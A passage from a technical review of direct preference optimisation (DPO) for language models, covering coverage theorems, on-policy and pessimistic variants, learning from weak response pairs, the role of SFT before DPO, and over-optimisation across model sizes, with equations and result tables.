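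$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\le O\big(C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big),\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\le O\big(C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The coefficient measures how much an error on familiar responses can grow when the policy moves to unfamiliar ones. RLHF needs only local coverage because its KL penalty is measured on the policy's own samples. This keeps the policy within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference, where $R$ is the largest reward the reward model can give. Without a limit on $R$, RLHF fails on the same counterexample, since the reward model could give C an enormous score. Assuming a limit is reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

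The RLHF guarantee is still weak at common settings. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy can diverge from the reference by up to 20 nats. It could then always give a response that the reference produces about twice in a billion attempts, and the local coefficient could reach about 500 million. The theorems show that DPO needs more coverage than RLHF, but not that RLHF has enough.

Song and colleagues tested the diagnosis by adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. They called the method HyPO, though it is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name. On Reddit summaries, starting from Pythia models after SFT, the penalty raised the win rate from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent at 1.4B parameters and cut KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1. At 2.8B, the win rate rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and KL divergence fell from 69.0 to 49.0.

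Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0 per cent before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. HyPO also penalised long answers in that experiment, so its use of fresh samples for the KL term may not explain all of its advantage over DPO. On summaries, HyPO still performed worse than full RLHF, which Song and colleagues suggest may mean that an explicit reward model generalises better.

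### How pre-training produces coverage

A base model's coverage comes from next-token training, but the loss from that training is a poor guide to it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why with a measure called the coverage profile. Write $\pi_D$ for the distribution that produced the training text and $\hat\pi$ for the trained model. For a threshold $N$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

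This is the share of responses from the data distribution that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under that distribution, so lower values are better. It allows for a few badly covered responses, whereas the coefficients above depend on the single worst one.

Cross-entropy, the usual pre-training loss, equals the average logarithm of the same ratio plus a constant that depends only on the data. Because it is an average, it can be low even when the model makes a minority of good responses far too unlikely. Suppose one model makes every good response 20 times too unlikely, which gives an average log-ratio of 3. Another gives 90 per cent of them exactly the right probability but has a log-ratio of 20 on the rest, for an average of 2. The second model has the lower cross-entropy, but 100 samples from it would almost never include a response from the remaining tenth, whereas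 the first makes no good response more than 100 times too unlikely.

Chen, Huang and colleagues saw this in small models trained on a graph reasoning task. KL divergence from the data improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage better predicted whether at least one of $N$ samples would be correct.

Next-token training can nevertheless produce good coverage, because its loss is logarithmic. If a model makes a training example $N$ times too unlikely, that example adds $\log N$ to its loss relative to the true distribution, so a model that did this on many examples could not have the lowest loss. Missing a rare response reduces coverage only slightly. A response with a true probability of 1 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing in a dataset of 50 examples. If it doesn't appear, the best-fitting model gives it zero probability. This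 makes the KL divergence infinite, but the model has missed only 1 per cent of responses.

Chen, Huang and colleagues' main theorem bounds the uncovered share for the model that fits the training data best. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, and part of it also shrinks as $1/\log N$. Unlike KL divergence, the bound does not depend directly on response length. The theorem assumes that some model in the family matches the data distribution exactly. The data must also contain good responses for the model to cover. In a simplified linear model, ordinary one-pass gradient descent covered long responses less well, and normalising the gradients removed the dependence on length.

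Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for success with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a scorer selects the best. For reinforcement learning, they say only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary. Their account of pre-training applies to a base model whatever method follows, including DPO, but their guarantee of success doesn't extend to DPO. In best-of-N, a scorer finds a good response among the samples, while DPO has to make that response common using comparisons that may not include it. A model with a good coverage profile can also fail the global condition in Song and colleagues' theorem.

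### On-policy data and repeated rounds

Coverage can improve during training if the model keeps generating new pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the new pairs while keeping the original reference model. A slightly better policy writes good responses more often, so the next round's pairs contain more information about what makes a response good.

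Let $\varepsilon$ be the remaining error in the policy's parameters, $R$ the largest allowed distance between the starting and target parameters, and $C$ the coverage coefficient. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of pairs needed are

$$n_{\text{fixed}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

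With $C=1{,}000{,}000$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, training would need about 100 million pairs with fixed data and about 4.6 million with on-policy data. The fixed-data figure is a worst-case lower bound for any method whose pairs all come from the starting model, including ordinary DPO.

The proof assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly and that policies belong to a simple linear family with known features. Coverage here compares how much responses vary along each feature under the two policies, so it can be much better than coverage of individual responses. Each batch must also contain at least about $C$ pairs, and the first batch has to come from the starting model, so on-policy training reduces the harm from poor coverage but doesn't remove it.

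Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds are enough, with no dependence on $C$, if half the pairs come from a fixed distribution designed to vary every feature. This would help a model with poor initial coverage, but nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a language model's responses.

In their experiments, a Pythia model after SFT kept improving over five rounds of on-policy DPO on Reddit summaries. Repeated training on the first round's pairs stopped helping early and then made the model worse. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with these length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

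| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31.97% |
| Fixed pairs, three passes | 41.26% |
| On-policy, one round | 39.83% |
| On-policy, two rounds | 43.16% |
| On-policy, three rounds | 45.44% |

The advantage appears only after the first round, as the theory predicts. But three on-policy rounds also provide about three times as many different labelled pairs as three passes over one set, so some of the gain may come from the extra labels. A fair control would use the same number of different pairs, all sampled from the starting model.

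### Pessimistic variants of DPO

When no new data are available, a method can instead discount responses that its data barely cover, which theorists call pessimism. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a method called PEPO. PEPO divides the preference data into several parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. It then combines the policies by giving each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

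In the three-response example, suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.9899, and another gives them 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. Taking the lower probability for each response gives 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.0001. After rescaling, A has 98 per cent of the probability and C has 1 per cent. The full method also adjusts each policy's probabilities before taking the minimum, which doesn't change the conclusion here. The minimum is low for C only because one of the policies gives C a low probability. The policies all start from the same model, so they could all give C a high probability, and then taking the minimum wouldn't help.

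PEPO needs only single-policy coverage, measured on the dataset. Let $C^*$ be the good policy's average ratio to the data distribution, taken over its own responses. For $N$ pairs, $|\mathcal X|$ prompts, $|\mathcal A|$ possible responses and a maximum reward of $R_{\max}$, the shortfall against the good policy is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{N}},$$

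with logarithmic factors left out. When $\beta$ is large, another bound shrinks as $1/(\beta N)$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$.

The theorem covers only the tabular setting, where the policy has a separate adjustable probability for every response and learns nothing about one from another. A language model has so many possible responses that $|\mathcal A|^2$ makes the bound numerically useless. The theorem still shows that pessimism can remove the need to cover every policy.

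Two earlier methods have single-policy guarantees for more general models. According to Barla and colleagues, χ²PO penalises departures from the reference model more strongly but assumes that the reference model generated the training responses. DPO combined with an SFT loss assumes a known policy that the data cover well. Neither assumption holds for UltraFeedback.

Barla and colleagues trained SFT models on that dataset and compared their AlpacaEval 2 answers with those of the starting model. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes and then declined sharply, and stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select its best version. At their best passes, the pessimistic methods had these win rates:

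| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO combines several policies at generation time, which may help for reasons unrelated to coverage. It also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so developers can't easily train the result further.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

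DPO can learn from responses that are worse than the ones developers want. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs of weak responses can help a stronger model. It proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses and become better than both.

They first removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on what remained. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to prefer its own answers to those of its 3B relative. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks:

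| Starting model | Pairs | Before | SFT on preferred responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO's gains were small, but SFT on the same preferred responses made every model worse. In the last test, reversing the preference lowered the score to 63.2, so the improvement depended on which response was labelled as preferred.

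The gains were much larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Its average on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 after DPO with answers by Qwen 2.5 3B as the preferred responses and answers by Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected ones. DPO on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which was built with much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised the average to 63.0. But the 3B model was much better than Tülu at mathematics, scoring 63.1 on the MATH benchmark compared with Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu may have learned some mathematics directly from its answers.

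The evidence is cleaner for school maths problems, of which Tülu solved 76.0 per cent and Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved 66.2 per cent. Tülu's score rose to 79.8 per cent after DPO on pairs in which the 1.5B model's answer was preferred over a 0.5B model's.

When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu with DPO on responses from 21 pairings of Qwen models, larger quality gaps between the preferred and rejected responses generally produced larger gains, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. But Tülu got worse when 72B answers were preferred over 32B or 14B answers. Both responses became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was suppressing behaviour better than Tülu's own. The strength of the 72B answers can't explain the harm by itself, because they helped when the rejected answers came from smaller models.

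Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Each model is a direction, and its accuracy depends on how close that direction is to the true one. Suppose the preferred teacher has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the true direction and the rejected teacher has 0.1. Moving towards the first and away from the second gives a net movement of 0.2 towards the true direction. A student with a similarity of 0.8 can therefore improve if the teachers' errors don't reinforce its own. They rarely do in high dimensions, but training must stop before the student absorbs too many of them.

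### Why weak pairs do not contradict the theory

The coverage theorems describe the worst case. Without enough coverage, nothing guarantees that DPO will move probability to good responses, but it still may. Song and colleagues give an example in which it does. Describe each response by two features:

- A has the features (0.5, 0.5).
- B has the features (1, 0).
- C has the features (0, 1).

Let the true reward be 1 times the first feature plus 10 times the second, so that B scores 1, A scores 5.5 and C scores 10. The paper prints these weights in the opposite order, but then C would be the worst response and the example would not work.

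The data again compare only A with B. A beats B by 4.5, and C differs from A exactly as A differs from B. A policy that relies on these features therefore also learns that C beats A by 4.5. Starting from equal probabilities, with $\beta=1$, the ideal policy gives C 0.989, A 0.011 and B 0.0001. This is almost the same as the "mostly C" policy above, but here it is correct. Moving probability to responses outside the data can be a serious failure or the whole benefit of training, depending on whether the model's features reflect quality.

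Song and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. With 100 responses described by 16 shared features, DPO raised the probability of the best response even though that response appeared in no training pair. With 500 responses that had no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

Geng and colleagues found that DPO can make a model overshoot. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned that more headings were better, and none of the pairs included a response rejected for having too many.

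Dataset coverage and model coverage also differed in these experiments. Tülu's training pairs were mostly weak, but the model already solved three-quarters of the school maths problems. In the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, every preferred response was correct, but the base model had almost no chance of writing one. DPO improved answers in the first case but produced no correct ones in the second. The two tasks differ in many other ways, but the results suggest that DPO's success depends more on whether the model can already produce good responses than on whether its training pairs contain them.

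All of Geng and colleagues' starting models had been through SFT, so it's unclear whether weak pairs would help a base model that seldom answers the question at all. Researchers could find out by sampling many answers per question from several base models, recording how often at least one is good, and then running DPO on each model with the same weak pairs.

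## Instruction tuning before DPO

A small amount of SFT before DPO can give much better results than DPO alone, at least when answers must follow a format that the base model rarely uses. Most of the evidence comes from *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025). Unlike most DPO research, it started from true base models and varied the amount of SFT before DPO.

### Dividing a budget between SFT and DPO

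Raghavendra and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and preference training. They did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, each using between 100 and 20,000 examples. SFT received all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the examples, and DPO received the rest. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and they repeated the experiments on smaller models from the same families, down to 1 billion parameters.

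They trained and tested each task separately:

| Task | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts with summaries | Human comparisons of summaries | Win rate against reference summaries |
| Helpfulness | Best-rated responses from HelpSteer | Best- and worst-rated responses from HelpSteer | Win rate against responses in HH-RLHF |
| Instruction following | Tülu 3 instruction data | Tülu 3 preference data | IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions |
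| School maths | GPT-4o solutions to GSM8k problems | An 8B model's solutions to Tülu 3 problems | Accuracy on GSM8k |

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, a mixture of SFT and DPO worked best, often with most of the examples going to DPO. Giving DPO all the examples was worse than keeping a small share for SFT. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT. In maths, a preference pair cost $0.0011 to produce, compared with $0.0023 for an SFT example.

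### DPO directly on a base model

Raghavendra and colleagues looked more closely at DPO without SFT in Llama base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. SFT improved all three models steadily as the data increased. DPO did little or nothing for the two smaller models on any task. With enough preference pairs, it improved the 8B model's summarisation and instruction following, but it improved the model's maths only modestly.

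They call this the cold-start problem and conclude that it affected every task. That conclusion is true in the sense that DPO alone always did worse than a good mixture, but DPO can still improve a base model, as it did the 8B one.

To find out how little SFT would be enough, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, with 10 per cent, 1 per cent or none of them reserved for SFT. Even a small share made a large difference in maths, while instruction following improved more gradually. They report that using less than 10 per cent of the examples for SFT raised scores on benchmarks such as GSM8k by 15 to 20 per cent. KTO benefited in the same way. At their batch size of 16, two passes through 1,000 SFT examples take only 125 updates.

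They then checked 50 GSM8k answers by hand, recording whether the final answer was correct, whether the model showed any step-by-step reasoning, and whether it followed the exact format in the training data. That format, which the prompt also described, was numbered steps followed by the final number on its own line. The base model often replied with just a word or phrase. DPO with 10,000 pairs produced more attempts at reasoning, but it didn't teach the exact format or make many more answers correct. Using 1,000 of the 10,000 examples for SFT fixed the format and raised accuracy substantially.

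The average length of the answers changed as follows:

| Training | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| None | 289 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples | 426 |
| SFT on 1,000 examples, then DPO on 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| DPO on 10,000 pairs | 568 |
| Responses in the training data | 457 |

The extra length after DPO alone was often rambling. In one problem, the correct price for a pair of boots is $104. The base model simply answered $200. After SFT, it set out the steps properly but subtracted $5 instead of adding it, and answered $94. After SFT and DPO, it answered correctly. The model trained only with DPO numbered its lines, then kept repeating the same meaningless sum. In this example, SFT seems to have taught the format and DPO to have corrected the reasoning.

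### How much of the gain comes from SFT itself

The cold-start result doesn't show that SFT makes DPO more effective. A model trained with SFT and then DPO could beat one trained only with DPO because SFT itself improved the model. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that in maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone, so much of the 15 to 20 per cent gain probably came from SFT. A test of SFT's effect on DPO would compare how much DPO improves the SFT model with how much it improves the base model, using the same preference pairs.

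DPO can improve maths performance after a full instruction-tuning stage. Geng and colleagues used DPO on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models to raise Tülu-3-8B-SFT's GSM8k score from 76.0 to 83.4 per cent. However, they didn't train the base model on those pairs.

### Why so little SFT might be enough

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the cold start to the distance between the base model's usual answers and the step-by-step format. DPO penalises departures from the reference model, so using the base model as the reference keeps the trained model close to answering without reasoning. A little SFT beforehand moves the base model towards the step-by-step format, which makes it a more suitable reference.

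When they ran DPO directly on the base model, weakening that penalty by lowering β raised maths scores only slightly, with both 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. This suggests that the penalty is not the main obstacle.

The training pairs suggest a different reason. Both responses in each maths pair came from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been through SFT on 1,000 maths examples. That much SFT is enough to teach the format, so in many pairs both responses probably followed it. Suppose the two responses share an opening $c$, such as "Step 1:", and then continue with different endings $e_w$ and $e_l$. The policy margin is

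$$\big[\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(e_w\mid x,c)\big]-\big[\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(e_l\mid x,c)\big].$$

When both responses in a pair start with the same opening, its probability cancels in the DPO loss, so DPO doesn't directly train the model to start answers that way, however many pairs share the opening. SFT raises the probability of every token in its examples, including the opening. Format markers later in the responses don't cancel exactly, because the text before them differs, but much of their effect should cancel. KTO has a similar problem if its good and bad examples share a format.

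Some of the pairs did reward format. GPT-4o scored each solution from 1 to 5, giving a correct solution 5 if its format was perfect and 4 if it wasn't. Incorrect solutions scored 3 with the right format and 2 without it. The base model still failed to learn the format, perhaps because few pairs differed in format or because the updates were too small. DPO used a tenth of the learning rate used for SFT, so a higher rate might have reduced the cold start.

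Coverage is also a plausible explanation. The model that wrote the pairs had received the same kind of SFT, on the same number of examples, as the model that started DPO with a 10 per cent SFT share. The pairs were therefore close to on-policy data for the 10 per cent model, whereas the base model would rarely have written anything like them. The experiment can't separate coverage from format, because a model is also unlikely to write a response in an unfamiliar format.

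Thakkar and colleagues hypothesise that base models are weak reward models until instruction tuning improves them. This fits the small amount of SFT less well than the explanation that SFT teaches a format. About 1,000 solutions would have to make the model much better at telling good answers from bad ones, even though they were all correct and so gave it no comparisons to learn from. Chen and colleagues found that SFT barely changed ranking accuracy, and three of the six models that Garg and colleagues tested became worse at judging maths after full instruction tuning. A format is much easier to learn from 1,000 solutions because it is the same in every one.

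SFT may only bring out a judging ability that the base model already had. If so, the base model's problem was not a lack of reward competence. A direct test would be to train the base model with SFT on solutions that follow the format but reach wrong answers. If DPO then added as much as it does after SFT on correct solutions, learning the format would be enough to explain the cold start.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* finds a small set of neurons linked to a behaviour, then identifies the few main patterns in which their activity varies. SFT changed these patterns substantially, while reward-based training mostly left them intact and changed how often or how strongly the model used them. If step-by-step solutions work similarly, SFT may establish a way of answering that DPO can then adjust. But the study covered only repetition and excessive agreement with users, which the models already displayed,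 so extending the result to a new answer format is speculative.

Instruction-tuned models can have cold-start problems too. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to reason about maths in Swahili with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to each question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, from one run per setting:

| Instruction-tuned model | Before training | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
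|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.8 | 51.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.8 | 53.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 |

The largest model began with the lowest score, which suggests that its answers failed for some reason other than weak maths. The study proposes that this model could learn the output format during GRPO while the smaller models needed SFT, but does not test this. Unlike ordinary DPO, GRPO lets a model learn from new answers as it improves, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, these models had already been instruction-tuned, and two of them gained from further SFT on the required kind of answer.

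### Two studies from 2026

DPO can match SFT without any SFT first if the task leaves no room for problems with format or coverage. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a base model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In each preference pair, the correct label was preferred and the incorrect one rejected. These are the best accuracies on about 40,000 validation examples:

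| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Each result comes from a single run, and Feng and Yang don't treat the differences as statistically significant. They attribute the success of DPO alone to the close resemblance between its training signal and that of SFT, and the mathematics bears this out. The model had an added output layer that scored the labels. Write $z$ for the correct label's score minus the incorrect one's. The two probabilities are then $\sigma(z)$ and $\sigma(-z)$, and the logarithm of their ratio is $z$. The DPO loss in the paper has no reference model, so the two losses are

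$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta z).$$

At $\beta=1$ they are identical, and at the study's value of 0.2 they differ only in scale. Every pair also contains both possible responses, so DPO can only move probability from one to the other. The result is therefore weak evidence about DPO on written answers.

Feng and Yang also tested DPO after SFT on text generation, training GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. They had only 131 training poems and measured how closely the characters in each continuation matched the original. The best gain was 0.28 points, about the same as the typical variation between random seeds. Every run on this task included SFT.

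Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, conclude that DPO needs an SFT start and that another method, ORPO, depends on one less. They worked with six models of 82 million to 8 billion parameters. Their tables of benchmark scores cover only models that began with SFT, so the size of the difference is unclear. These are the scores after training on UltraFeedback:

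| Model | Measure | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 6.2% | 17.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 7.4% | 18.9% | 12.9% |

DPO more than doubled the AlpacaEval win rates of the two larger models but lowered their MT-Bench scores. Starting from an SFT model evidently doesn't guarantee that DPO will help on every measure. The MT-Bench scores use only twenty questions per judge, so they are less reliable than the AlpacaEval win rates.

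Feng and Pilanci print two sample answers from Llama-3.1-8B after DPO without SFT. When asked what glucose does in the body, the model gave a clear, well-organised explanation. When given the opening of a film review to continue, it produced a confused chat reply that congratulated itself on enjoying *The Lion King*. As in the experiments by Tunstall and colleagues, a base model trained with DPO but not SFT could produce a good answer, but not reliably.

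### Combining the two stages in ORPO

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, trains on preference pairs and SFT examples at the same time. It uses each preferred response twice, once as an example to imitate and once in a comparison with the rejected response. *RainbowPO* (2024) writes the loss on one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right).$$

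Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average per-token probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, calculated as $\exp\big(\tfrac{1}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. Averaging reduces the effect of length, as it does in SimPO. The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred response. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the odds of the two responses. Neither term uses a reference model.

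Suppose $p_w=0.4$ and $p_l=0.3$. The odds are 0.67 and 0.43, so their ratio is 1.56. The SFT term pushes $\log p_w$ upwards with a strength of 1. The comparison adds a push of

$$\lambda\;\sigma(-\log 1.56)\;\frac{1}{1-p_w}\approx 0.65\,\lambda.$$

Feng and Pilanci list values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2. At 0.1, the SFT push is about 15 times as strong as the push from the comparison, while at 2, the comparison is slightly stronger. With a small $\lambda$, ORPO is therefore mostly SFT with a mild penalty on rejected responses.

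The SFT term also lets a base model learn a format shared by both responses at the same time as the preference. If both responses begin with "Step 1:", the model learns little about that opening from the comparison, but the SFT term still makes it more likely.

*ORPO* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that a reward model preferred ORPO's responses to those from SFT and RLHF at every model size tested, and that ORPO's win rate against DPO rose with model size. Two versions of Mistral-7B trained with ORPO scored 7.23 and 7.32 on MT-Bench, far above the 4.76 that Tunstall and colleagues got from the same base model with DPO alone. The small lead over their 7.00 for SFT followed by DPO is little evidence that ORPO is better, because the training details differ.

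ORPO's results suggest that a separate SFT stage isn't essential, but they don't show that a base model can do without SFT, or that combining SFT and preference optimisation in one stage is better. In Feng and Pilanci's experiments on three 7B and 8B models and three datasets, DPO had a higher length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate than ORPO in all nine comparisons. The models in those runs had all already been through SFT, so ORPO's own SFT term had less to add.

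### Choosing the SFT checkpoint

The SFT stage can affect DPO's results even when the SFT data stay the same. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the SFT learning rate from the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO with unchanged settings. The SFT models improved moderately, but the gains after DPO were larger. The lower SFT rate raised one of Llama's post-DPO benchmark scores from 17.3 to 19.4 and one of Mistral's from 12.5 to 16.7.

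A lower SFT learning rate generally leaves the model closer to its base weights. This fits the finding that a small amount of SFT can be enough, and it suggests that heavier SFT may leave DPO with a worse starting point. But the study kept DPO's settings fixed, and those settings may have suited the checkpoints trained with a lower learning rate better.

Developers of open models often hold the SFT checkpoint fixed while they tune DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and a length-corrected form of DPO from one early SFT checkpoint, using UltraFeedback. For the 70B model, it compared DPO learning rates on two sets of preference data, again with an older SFT checkpoint. These experiments helped the developers choose a method and its settings, but they don't show how a different SFT checkpoint would have changed the gain from DPO.

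*Olmo 3* (2025) tests whether more SFT could replace DPO. It takes a model that has already been through SFT and trains it further on the preferred responses from the DPO data, which Qwen3-32B had written. This lowered scores on every evaluation, while DPO on the full pairs improved the same model. Geng and colleagues saw the same pattern with weak responses. These results suggest that once a model has learned how to answer, imitating more examples can harm it even when comparisons between those examples and worse ones still help.

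The Olmo team also compared starting reinforcement learning from the SFT model and from the DPO model. The DPO model generally scored higher after this training. The SFT model came close on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems on which scores were hard to improve further after DPO, but it never overtook the DPO model on any evaluation.

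## Model size and length of pre-training

Larger base models tend to withstand DPO better than smaller ones, but they often need a lower learning rate. Very long pre-training can make a model easier to damage. A larger model or longer pre-training therefore does not guarantee a larger gain from DPO.

A model with more parameters has more capacity to fit preferences, so DPO may teach it those preferences without disturbing its other abilities. It may also tolerate more training before its writing gets worse. The learning rate and β that suit a small model may be wrong for a large one, and if so, comparing the two at fixed settings would be misleading. Length of pre-training is a separate property, because developers can train a model of any size on more or less text. Nearly all the evidence on size and length of pre-training comes from base models that had been through SFT.

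### Over-optimisation in small models

A policy trained against an imperfect reward can keep scoring higher on that reward while its answers get worse, a problem called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model on its labels, optimised against that second model, and tracked the gold-standard score.

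DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same pattern as in methods that have one. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and size, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell.

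The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between policy and reference, and $a$ and $b$ for two fitted constants. Then

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The curve peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$. The best policy is about 55 nats from the reference if $a/b$ is 3, and about 7 nats if $a/b$ is 2. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the curve's fit doesn't show that DPO and RLHF fail for the same reason.

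The 1B model did worst. At the same β, it moved much further from its reference model than the larger models did, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. Under DPO, however, in most runs with a weak constraint, it wrote its best summaries after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

Small models also relied more on length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted its implicit reward much better for the 1B model than for the other two. They suggest that a model with limited capacity learns simple features of the preferred responses first. Holding a model close to its reference had a similar effect at every size, so it would not necessarily make a small model learn subtler preferences. Penalising length did not stop over-optimisation in the 2.8B model.

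In these experiments, IPO policies with higher reward accuracy tended to have higher win rates, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, reward accuracy did not predict win rate. With DPO and SLiC, the two measures had little or no relationship. Comparing base models of different sizes could therefore make it seem that better reward models gain more from DPO, even if reward competence contributed nothing.

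These results come from one old model family, mostly on one task. The problem has not disappeared with size since then. Barla and colleagues saw newer 7B and 8B models improve for a few passes of DPO and then decline sharply. Even a single pass can harm a modern model if the settings are wrong.

### How the best settings change with size

The best learning rate depends on β, which affects how quickly a pair's gradient weight falls as its margin grows. If training has widened the margin by 30 nats relative to the reference, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.23 with β at 0.04, but only to 0.43 with β at 0.01. A low β therefore keeps the weight high for longer, and a high learning rate makes each update larger, so researchers have to tune the two together.

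Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, did this for five Qwen3 models. They gave each base model the same SFT on about 1.9 million examples, then ran DPO for one pass over 258,622 preference pairs from Olmo 3's training data. All five models shared a grid of nine settings, and each had some extra settings of its own. The table shows the best combination of learning rate and β for chat, which language models judged, and for fixed benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following:

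| Qwen3 model | Best for chat | Best for fixed benchmarks | Best over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 1.7B | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
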